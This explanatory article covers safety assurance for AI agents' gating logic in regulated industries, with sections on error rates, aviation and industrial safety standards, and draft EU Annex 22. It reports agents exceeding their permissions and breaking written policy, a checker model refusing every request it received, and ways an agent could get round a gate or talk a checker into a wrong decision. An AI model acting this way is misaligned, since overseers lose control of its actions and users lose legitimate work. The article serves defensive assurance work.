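# Safety assurance for AI agents in regulated settings: the evidence an auditor needs about gating logic

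## What gating logic is and what an auditor must judge

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. Once a company connects it to a purchasing system, a payment service or a database of patient records, some of that text places orders, transfers money or changes records. In regulated industries such as pharmaceuticals, banking and aviation, a company may have to show an outsider that such a system is acceptably safe. Safety assurance is the work of producing and evaluating the evidence for this.

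Much of that evidence concerns the agent's gating logic, or gate, which is the part of the system that allows, refuses or escalates each action before it takes effect. Escalating an action means passing it to a person to decide. An auditor must judge whether the evidence about the gate is good enough to trust.

### From proposal to effect

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an agent: a model, written instructions, sometimes a memory, and the tools through which the model reaches other systems. Controls and logging software surround these parts.

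The parts work in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. For example, the call might be for a purchase order to supplier 4471 for €3,200. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the record. The model then generates its next call from the longer record, and the loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or someone stops it.

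So the model never operates the purchasing system directly, and the gate sits between the model's proposal and its effect. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, calls this point the tool-dispatch boundary, where software can still inspect an action before it has outside consequences. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, describes the gate as a function that takes the tool, the values in the call, the current state of the run and the policy in force, and returns allow, prompt or deny. "Prompt" is that system's form of escalation.

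Writing a company's rules into the model's instructions is simpler than building gates, but the agent can still break them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent that handled simulated airline customers. The agent's tools executed any well-formed call, including cancellations that the airline's written policy forbade. With a small model, GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. Four gates written in ordinary code raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. The same gates fired in 43 of 250 runs with a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Newer models may well break such rules less often, but a permissive tool will still carry out a violation without reporting an error.

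### An invented purchasing agent

Suppose a drug manufacturer has an agent that orders raw materials. The company and its figures are invented. The agent's gate applies one rule to every order:

*Release the order if the supplier is on the approved list AND the amount is at most €5,000 AND a learned risk score is below a threshold. Otherwise escalate it to a buyer.*

The agent places 200,000 orders a year. Of these, 2,000 (1%) should be stopped because the agent has ordered the wrong grade of a solvent, repeated last week's order, or acted on a forged message from a supplier. The other 198,000 are fine.

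The set-up is plausible. Koch works through an example of a procurement agent with an approved-vendor rule and a €5,000 limit, a figure chosen only for illustration. The drug maker MSD is building a software layer that enforces policy while agents run, and IMDA reports that the company wants this in place before it enables the higher levels of autonomy.

### Fixed rules, learned checks and people

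The conditions on supplier and amount are fixed rules, written as ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input. An engineer can read such a rule, prove things about it and test it on either side of its limit. In Koch's analysis, a requirement suits a fixed rule when it is clear-cut and the relevant facts are available before the action. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" qualifies, but Koch leaves "Supplier ranking should remain fair" to design, periodic audit and human review. A fixed rule can still be a bad one. Of the four gates that Reddy and colleagues built, one was right all 161 times it fired and another was right only 5% of the time, although both were deterministic.

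The risk score is a learned check, meaning that a trained model decides the condition, usually by producing a score. Nobody can tell from the model's internals which orders it will pass, so the evidence has to be statistical. It comes from running the check on many orders whose correct treatment is known and counting the mistakes. Some learned checks give different results on the same input, so a single test run of such a check is weak evidence about the next. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one product's checker three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, and it let through 13, then 10, then 16 of them.

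The buyer is also part of the gating logic. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, lists typical triggers for calling in a person: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a threshold. To judge this component, an auditor needs evidence about how people work, including what they see on the screen, how many requests they receive in a day and how often they catch a bad one. The auditor cannot assume that they catch bad requests reliably. In one experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), human reviewers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

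Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, has a gate with all three components. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list that allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and a further rule that allows edits inside the user's own project. A language model judges nearly everything else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user. An auditor would need separate evidence about the list, the model and the user, because strong evidence that the list works would not show that the model or the user makes sound decisions.

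### Two errors and the threshold between them

A gate can go wrong in two directions. A false allow is an action that the gate lets through and should have stopped or escalated. A false block is an action that the gate stops or escalates and should have let through. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- false allow rate = false allows ÷ all actions that the gate should have stopped or escalated
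- false block rate = false blocks ÷ all actions that the gate should have let through

Terms for these error rates vary. Yang and colleagues call the false allow rate the "miss rate", while Anthropic calls the false allow and false block rates the "false-negative rate" and "false positive rate". *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), a study of AI decisions about the licensed use of people's likenesses, counts a needless request for verification as a false block. That convention fits the purchasing agent, whose gate never refuses an order outright, so its false blocks are good orders that sit in a buyer's queue.

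A threshold is the value of a quantity or score at which the gate's decision changes, such as the €5,000 limit. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action. Under its strictest policy, the gate refuses the action if it finds no such sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80. A high score means safety in that gate but risk in the purchasing example, where raising the threshold therefore releases more orders. Some of these are good orders that no longer have to go to a buyer, and others are bad orders that would have been held. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Unless the score separates good orders from bad ones perfectly, no threshold will avoid both holding good orders and releasing bad ones.

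Anthropic's figures give an idea of the size of the trade-off. The language model in Claude Code's gate works in two stages. The first is quick and is told to err on the side of blocking, and the second is slower and reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Adding the second stage has the same effect as a more lenient threshold, though it doesn't change the threshold itself. The table applies the measured rates to the invented company's orders, as if those rates described its whole gate.

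| | Quick stage alone (strict) | Both stages (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| False allow rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Bad orders released, of 2,000 | 132 | 340 |
| Good orders escalated, of 198,000 | 16,830 | 792 |

The rates come from programming work, and the false allow rates rest on only 52 dangerous actions, so the lower half of the table is an illustrative calculation, not a forecast. It shows why a small false block rate matters so much when bad orders are rare. Buyers receive 18,698 orders a year under the strict setting, of which one in ten should be stopped, compared with 2,452 under the lenient setting, of which two in three should be stopped.

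The strict setting releases 208 fewer bad orders than the lenient one, but it isn't necessarily safer, because those orders go to the buyers' queue and the buyers still have to spot them. The strict setting sends buyers 1,868 bad orders, and the lenient one sends 1,660. If the longer queue lowers the share of bad orders that buyers catch by more than about a ninth, more bad orders get through under the strict setting.

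A checker's false allow rate can also fall without its judgment improving. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 forbidden actions to 1. But the stronger model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. An auditor who saw only the drop in misses would have recorded an improvement, even though false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

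### Built right, or the right thing to build

Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a product with its specification, from validation, which compares it with what its users need in the place where they will use it. NASA's guidance for systems engineers ties verification to the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation to the question "Was the right end product realized?" *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which the US Food and Drug Administration wrote for medical devices but considers applicable to any software, makes much the same distinction.

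For the purchasing agent, verification would establish that the gate releases an order of exactly €5,000 and escalates one of €5,000.01. Validation would assess whether a per-order limit is the right one. An agent that needs €9,000 worth of solvent can place two orders of €4,500, and each will satisfy the amount rule. Koch points out more generally that an agent's steps may each look harmless but add up to something unacceptable.

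There is good evidence that validation should come first. Yang and colleagues examined 143 actions in which programming agents had exceeded their permissions. In 132 cases, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. The checkers let through most of these actions, but they had little way of knowing the missing rules. When the researchers added those rules to the requests, the share of forbidden actions that got through fell from between 67% and 92%, depending on the product, to between 8% and 26%. They derived the added rules from the same answer key that they used for marking, so the result shows what a checker can do with complete rules, which a real company will rarely have. Still, most of the checkers' apparent errors came from gaps in the specification.

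ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. So if the requirement mentioned only single orders, the purchasing gate could pass an audit and earn a certificate while still letting split orders through.

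In the ISO/IEC document, verification means confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about past events or results, and validation means confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A statement that someone has "validated" a gate may therefore mean less than a software engineer would assume.

### The auditor's questions

The FDA concedes that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough, and it ties the amount to the danger the software poses. Standards for safety-critical software formalize this as integrity levels, which rise with the severity of a failure. At every level, an auditor of the purchasing agent must find out six things.

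1. Is the rule right? Someone chose €5,000, the approved list and the threshold on the risk score. The auditor needs to see which harms they had in mind, and whether orders that pass all three conditions can still cause them.

2. Is it implemented as written? This includes what happens when a part fails. If the supplier database does not respond, the gate must either release the order or hold it. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed when a gate crashed, to avoid extra false blocks. The products that Yang and colleagues tested block it. For a drug manufacturer the first choice would be hard to defend, and a one-line statement of the rule would not reveal it.

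3. Can it be bypassed? *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a theorem on this. If a gate is deterministic, contains no language model and stands in the path of every action, then nothing the agent's model writes can cause a forbidden action to run. The conditions do the work, and they are what the auditor has to check. An agent that can also email suppliers, or edit the approved list, has a way round. A learned check has a further weakness, because the agent may talk it into a wrong decision. For that reason Anthropic strips the agent's own prose from what its checker reads.

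4. How often does it err? The auditor needs both rates, measured on the same version of the gate and on orders like the company's own, with the number of cases behind each.

5. Does it stay that way? FDA traced 242 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 to software, and in 192 of them, or 79%, the defect had entered with a change made after the product's release. Its guidance asks manufacturers to re-establish validation after every change, even a small one. For the purchasing agent a change could be a new model behind the risk score or a new threshold.

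6. Who besides the builder has checked? FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and prefers an independent evaluation, above all where the risk is high. Hiring an outsider does not settle the matter. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who audits on the company's behalf and under its control is still carrying out a first-party activity, the same category as the company checking itself.

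## What standards for safety-critical software require

Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and cars faced the auditor's problem long before language-model agents existed, and they wrote standards to address it. The standards use different terms but share a method. Developers look for hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and grade each one by how bad the outcome could be. The grade determines how rigorous the work has to be. The standard lists what developers must show at that grade, and they produce evidence for each item.

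Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the method into eight steps. For an autopilot, engineers describe the environment (weather, sensors, crew), state what the autopilot must do in it, and look for circumstances in which that behavior in that environment could cause harm. They write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. They specify how the autopilot will work only after this check, then verify that the finished product satisfies the safety requirements. Finally, they assemble the whole argument for whoever decides whether the aircraft may fly.

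The steps repeat because a safeguard can create new hazards. A fire suppression system in an electronics bay may fail or go off when it shouldn't. In the purchasing example, sending doubtful orders to a buyer reduces the hazard of bad orders but can cause a medicine to run short while a needed order waits in the queue.

### DO-178C: aircraft software

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets its regulations. DO-178C is a modest revision of the 1992 standard DO-178B, and most research on how well the approach works concerns the older version.

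Safety engineers grade the software before DO-178C applies. They ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if a function stopped working, worked wrongly or acted when it should not. The worst effect sets the software's level. The table gives the number of objectives at each level, according to Rapita Systems, a supplier of avionics testing tools.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight-hour | Objectives |
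|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, or serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

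A drug manufacturer could grade its purchasing agent similarly. A repeated order wastes money, but the wrong grade of solvent could injure patients if it got into a medicine, so the agent's grade would depend on whether the company's tests of incoming materials would reliably catch the mistake.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the figure of 10⁻⁹. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 potential catastrophes. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet to about one, each of the 100 must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

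An objective states what developers must achieve and largely leaves the method to them. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows ten groups of objectives. They cover planning, development, checks on the requirements, checks on the design, checks on the code, tests of the integrated program, and checks on the verification work itself. The remaining groups cover configuration management (keeping track of which version of everything is in use), quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. The evidence comes in 22 kinds of record, including plans, requirements, source code, test cases, test results, problem reports and trace data, which link each requirement to its code and tests.

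RTCA never published an overall argument for what these records together establish, so *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed one from the standard's text. At Level D, developers must establish two main claims. The first is that the software's written requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft system needs from it. The second is that the finished program satisfies those requirements, handles abnormal inputs and works on the actual computer. Level C adds the intermediate stages, such as detailed low-level requirements and the software's architecture, which account for much of the increase from 26 objectives to 62. Levels A and B add few objectives but require people other than the author to check more of the work, and Level A also requires tests to meet a strict criterion called MC/DC.

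DO-178C covers "parameter data items", which are values in a separate file that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers must verify the file together with the program, or test the program over every range the values could take. In the purchasing gate, the €5,000 limit, the approved list and the threshold on the risk score could all be parameter data items. If a company tested the code thoroughly but later edited the limit in a settings file, its evidence would be about a gate it no longer runs.

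DO-178C does not cover safety analysis. Holloway and Graydon point out that its objectives concern correctness, and that correct software is safe only if a separate process has supplied the right requirements. Even a gate built to Level A would therefore pass the split orders from the purchasing example.

### IEC 61508: industrial protection systems

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a general standard for automatic protection systems, and several industries have their own versions of it. The standard separates the equipment under control, such as a chemical reactor, from the safety function that keeps the equipment in a safe state, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high.

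ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, lists three ways to reduce risk, in order of priority: design the danger out, add guards and protective devices, and inform the users. IEC 61508 deals mainly with guards. The scheme fits AI agents fairly well, with the agent as the equipment and the gate as its guard. Designing the danger out would mean giving the agent no tool that can place an order.

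The grade, called a safety integrity level (SIL), applies to the safety function and depends on how much risk the function must remove. Suppose that without protection the reactor would reach a dangerous pressure once in 10 years, and that the company can tolerate an accident once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That is a probability of 0.002, which corresponds to SIL 2 in the middle column of the table.

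| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand column applies when the function has to act no more than once a year, and the right-hand column applies when it has to act more often or continuously. The choice depends on how often the function has to act, not how often the equipment runs. For example, few cars ever need their airbags, although the electronics behind them are on whenever the car is.

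The two columns agree at one demand a year. A function that has to act once a year and fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is roughly 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and both figures are on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If a function has to act more often, the same failure probability per demand produces more accidents, so the low-demand (middle) column would overstate its safety. The purchasing gate faces 2,000 bad orders a year, so the right-hand column applies, and a vendor would be wrong to compare the gate's failure rate per order with the middle column.

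Calling software "SIL 3" mostly describes how people built it, not a measured failure rate. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in 1,140 years, far longer than anyone has observed a piece of software. Engineers can calculate a rate for hardware from how often components wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that a design mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore sets conditions on redundancy and the quality of the design work in addition to requiring a calculated failure probability, and for software it specifies development and testing techniques by level.

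IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Much of what an agent can do wrong in a bank or an insurance office, such as paying the wrong person or disclosing a record, falls outside that definition. A bank can use the standard's method, but it would be odd for it to claim a safety integrity level (SIL).

### What four other standards add

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its grades run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding, and depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent it. The last factor, controllability, also applies well to agents. An order that a buyer can cancel the next morning deserves a lower grade than a payment that nobody can recall. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that ISO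 26262 covers the failure of electrical and electronic items, such as a stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, but not the decision whether to fit one, which might matter more for safety.

For AI, the important addition is ISO 21448, which deals with harm that occurs when nothing has failed. For example, a car may brake hard on a motorway because its camera system misidentifies a shadow as a pedestrian. The camera is intact and the code matches its specification, but the system isn't good enough at telling shadows from people. The standard's subject is known as the safety of the intended functionality, and it covers such performance limits as well as foreseeable misuse by the driver. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and improve the function or restrict its use when they find one. They also test in varied conditions to discover dangerous situations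 nobody has anticipated.

Most false allows by a learned check happen without a fault in any component. If a forged supplier message gets a low risk score, a search for the broken part will find nothing to repair. An auditor who looks only for faults may then conclude that the check works. ISO 21448 suggests asking instead for a list of the conditions known to make the check fail, what the company did about each, and how hard it looked for more.

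IEC 62304 covers medical device software and assigns it to one of three classes based on whether a failure could cause no injury, a non-serious injury, or serious injury or death. It puts unusual emphasis on maintenance and on "software of unknown provenance", components that the manufacturer did not develop under the standard. The manufacturer has to state what it needs from such a component and, for the higher classes, review the supplier's published list of known defects. A language model rented from an AI company is a fairly extreme example of such software.

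UL 4600 applies to autonomous products that operate without a human driver or supervisor. It requires the developer to write a structured argument that the product is safe, respond to long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and keep measuring whether the argument's assumptions hold in operation. It doesn't prescribe a development process.

### Does the process make the software safe?

UL 4600 represents one side of a long dispute over what evidence a standard should require. DO-178C and much of IEC 61508 require evidence that developers carried out certain work, while critics would prefer evidence that the result is safe. Graydon and Holloway observe that no objective in DO-178C directly measures what the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct. The objectives concern things an assessor can check, such as whether somebody reviewed the requirements.

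The defence of software standards such as DO-178B starts with aviation's safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no passenger aircraft destroyed in an accident that investigators attributed to software failure. Software has also prevented many crashes. Rushby credits a system that warns pilots when they are approaching the ground with largely eliminating a type of accident that had caused half of all aviation deaths.

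Both papers predate the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby take these crashes into account and make the narrower claim that no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed. They trace the MAX crashes to requirements that didn't deal properly with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Daniels had already found the same pattern in older incidents, including an Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw. In most of them, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

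Certified avionics software very rarely departs from its requirements with serious results, but it is much harder to say whether DO-178C is the reason. Graydon and Holloway object that conformance and safety may both result from something else, such as careful developers, and that nobody has properly measured even the correlation. Rushby lists other plausible explanations: investigators study every accident and the industry learns from it; aircraft change slowly and resemble one another; and only a few companies write the software, most of them with long experience, and manufacturers like Boeing and Airbus have watched them closely.

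Daniels cites an analysis by Andy German, who examined software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. The analysis covers one set of software and uses one method of finding anomalies, so it doesn't show that the levels are useless. But the tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower for Level A than for Level B, so one would hope to find fewer anomalies in Level A code.

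Better data will be hard to get. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that nobody can judge these standards by counting faults or failures, because software of this quality isn't expected to show any. Daniels instead proposes an experiment in which teams would verify existing open-source software to each level in turn and count the defects they found for the effort spent.

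Rushby has a theoretical answer to the puzzle of how more evidence of correctness can justify a claim about failure rates. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long people used it. The standard of comparison is what the requirements should have been, and not what somebody wrote down. No assessor would declare a program perfect, but an assessor might accept that it is *possibly* perfect and put a probability on that. Then, for a randomly chosen occasion on which the software has to act:

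P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

More evidence of correctness lowers the probability that the software is imperfect, and testing lowers the probability that imperfect software will fail. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on extensive random testing to bring the second probability below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it relies entirely on evidence of correctness.

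Rushby doubts that Level A delivers a probability of imperfection near 10⁻⁹. Several incidents suggest that recent software fails at a rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If extensive whole-aircraft testing accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, the work under DO-178B may contribute a factor of only about 10⁻⁴. These figures are rough, but they illustrate how much may depend on whole-aircraft testing, for which DO-178B gives developers no credit.

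Defenders also make more practical arguments, several of which Graydon and Holloway report from a 2014 workshop. A demanding standard may teach good practice, keep out incompetent developers, and give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Daniels warns that if nobody knows why the standard works, dropping objectives to save money could remove the part that makes it work.

Judging safety by a tailored argument also has problems. Rushby mentions the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006 and whose safety case an independent review found worthless. People often say that flexible standards need more competent regulators than prescriptive ones do. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) treated this claim as an open empirical question and sketched studies that could test it.

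Aviation's safety record supports an auditor of agents in treating disciplined process as good evidence that a fixed rule does what its requirement states, but as much weaker evidence that the requirement is right. A company can't assume it will match that record merely by following the same documents. Much of what may have kept aircraft safe, such as slow change and decades of shared accident reports, is missing from a business that may replace its agent's model several times a year.

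### Where language models break the method

The standards assume that the software's behaviour is written down, first as requirements and then as code that a reviewer can read. In a language model, most of the behaviour comes from training data and is stored in billions of numerical weights. A reviewer can't point to the weights that implement a given requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run also loses most of its value, because a single input can run nearly all of a neural network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs.

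ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes functions built with machine learning as "less specification-driven", since data define their behaviour. A function that keeps learning in use also drifts away from what the developers tested. Some safety standards forbid AI outright. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the supplier of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so the supplier can't do the hazard analysis, and each company that deploys the model has to do its own.

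TR 5469 classifies uses of AI in two ways. The first is by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I technology. They can't fully do so for Class II, but other methods can establish the properties that safety requires. No such methods are known for Class III. The second classification is by what the AI does. It ranges from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, to AI that affects the function only indirectly, to AI that engineers have separated so well that it can't affect the function.

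The parts of the purchasing system fall into different categories of this scheme. The two fixed rules are ordinary software and need no AI class. The language model that proposes orders is outside the safety function but affects it, because the gate has to block more orders when the model proposes more bad ones. The learned risk score makes decisions inside the safety function, which is the most demanding use in the scheme.

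TR 5469 also covers a conventional safety function placed around equipment that an AI controls. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this arrangement, at least where checking a result is simpler than producing it. Developers then need strong assurance of the safety function, but can know much less about the AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, without a detailed model of how its body works.

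Rushby's formula shows how much a guard can reduce risk. Suppose that 1% of the agent's orders break the supplier or amount rule, and that an auditor puts the chance of any dangerous flaw in those two rules at 1 in 1,000. Rushby argues that one can multiply such probabilities because whether the guard is perfect doesn't depend on how reliable the guarded system is. The chance that an order breaks a rule and still gets through is therefore at most 1 in 100,000. This bound doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the language model.

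The learned risk score is known to err sometimes, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the case for it rests entirely on how often it fails. The company cannot always replace it with a fixed rule. Code can compare an amount with a limit, and it could compare a solvent's grade with the production recipe if the company keeps recipes in a usable form, but no comparably simple check can detect a well-forged message.

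TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements that an auditor could hold them to. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will be a technical specification, which can set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which keeps the original's scope, including conventional safety functions around AI. The series was still in draft in spring 2026. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, closed on 11 April.

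## How current regulations treat agents built on language models

Regulators have begun to write rules for AI in medicines, banking and aviation, and the EU has a general AI law. But in December 2026, an auditor of the purchasing agent would find little in them that applies directly. Some of the documents exclude language models, others are drafts, and the EU law's main duties have not taken effect. Older rules still bind the company whatever technology it uses.

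### Draft Annex 22: medicines for the EU market

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that drug manufacturers follow to keep their products safe and consistent. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition on AI, *Annex 22*. It covers machine learning in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

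The draft allows a model in these applications only if it is static and deterministic. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", but companies may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

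*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. An auditor therefore has to classify the purchasing system part by part. The supplier and amount rules are not machine learning and fall under Annex 11, the guideline on computerised systems. Annex 22 would allow the risk score if it comes from a conventional classifier that the company trained on past orders and then froze. Annex 22 would bar the language model that writes the orders if ordering solvent is a critical application. The company could argue that its tests of incoming materials make the impact of ordering indirect, provided those tests are reliable.

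The exclusion may not remain in the final annex. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors are drafting the annex, found support for generative AI among respondents to the consultation. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, considered whether "guardrails", which include gates, could make the use of generative AI acceptable. EMA asked the experts questions close to those an auditor would ask. These covered what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on a guardrail, how the guardrail could stay effective when the model behind it changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

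EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The associations' members would benefit from a looser rule, so it matters whether the speakers brought test results or only opinions. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission the final text of Annex 22, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, put publication in early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the annex was still a draft on 4 November and that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. An auditor can't hold a company to the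 draft but can use it to judge what evidence inspectors are likely to expect for a learned check.

### Which clauses a gate could meet

A gate made of fixed rules and a frozen classifier could probably meet every clause, but one that used a rented language model for its risk score would have trouble meeting several, even if regulators dropped the exclusion.

**Acceptance criteria.** Before testing starts, an expert in the process must approve the performance measures and the values that count as a pass. The draft's suggested measures include sensitivity and specificity, which for the purchasing gate are one minus the false allow rate and one minus the false block rate. They also include accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Accuracy would be a poor choice here because only 1% of the orders are bad, so a gate that released everything would be 99% accurate.

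The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company therefore needs to know how often its buyers let a bad order through when they checked every order themselves. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured the equivalent figure. An expert could recheck old orders, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten bad ones.

**Test data.** The data must cover common and rare variations of the intended use, with enough cases in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. Obvious subgroups for the gate are wrong grades, repeated orders and forged messages. The draft recommends against generated test data and requires a full justification from anyone who uses it. This would apply to a company that has seen few forgeries and wants to generate more with a language model.

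Developers must not have used the test data to build the model. Staff who have seen the data should stay out of training or, where that is impossible, work alongside a colleague who has not seen it. A company that trains its own classifier can lock away some test orders before training begins. PIC/S also accepts data captured after training has finished, so a company could test a fixed version of a language model on orders placed after the supplier completed it. Each new version would need fresh orders, and the supplier would have to keep the old ones out of its training data. Drapeau therefore goes a little too far in arguing that nobody can prove test data is independent of a language model whose training data they can't inspect.

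During testing, the system must record which features of the input contributed to a decision, and someone must review whether they are relevant. For a fixed rule, the log can show which condition failed. For a classifier, the draft mentions SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature, such as a supplier's new bank account, raised or lowered the score.

A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online describes a mistake that such a review might catch. A drug company used an AI tool to grade reports of manufacturing problems by risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where reports lacked those words, it graded every problem medium or low. The quality team approved each grade because each looked reasonable, and reviewers noticed the mistake only when they compared several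 months of results. If someone had examined the features the tool used beforehand, its reliance on a few words might have been obvious.

A language model can explain its decision in fluent prose, but Drapeau warns that the explanation is just more output. It may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

**Confidence thresholds.** The draft suggests considering whether a model should return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. In the purchasing gate, an undecided order would go to a buyer. Testers can compare a classifier's confidence scores with how often it is right. They can try the same with a language model, but its word probabilities don't estimate whether a statement is true, so the company would have to test their calibration before relying on them.

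**Change control.** The company must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. If it gives the agent a newer language model but doesn't change how the gate scores risk, the orders reaching the gate may still look different, so the old test results may no longer hold. The draft also requires monitoring for such drift in the inputs. A company can do all this for a gate on its own servers, but if an AI supplier hosts the checker and can alter it without notice, the company may not know that it needs to retest.

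When a person makes the final decision, the draft allows companies to test the model less, but they must then monitor the person's training and consistency as they would for any manual process, and may have to review every output. In the purchasing example, the company would need records of how reliably its buyers catch bad orders. The consultant in Pharmaceutical Online considers this monitoring harder than testing the model, since most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

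### Is determinism the right requirement?

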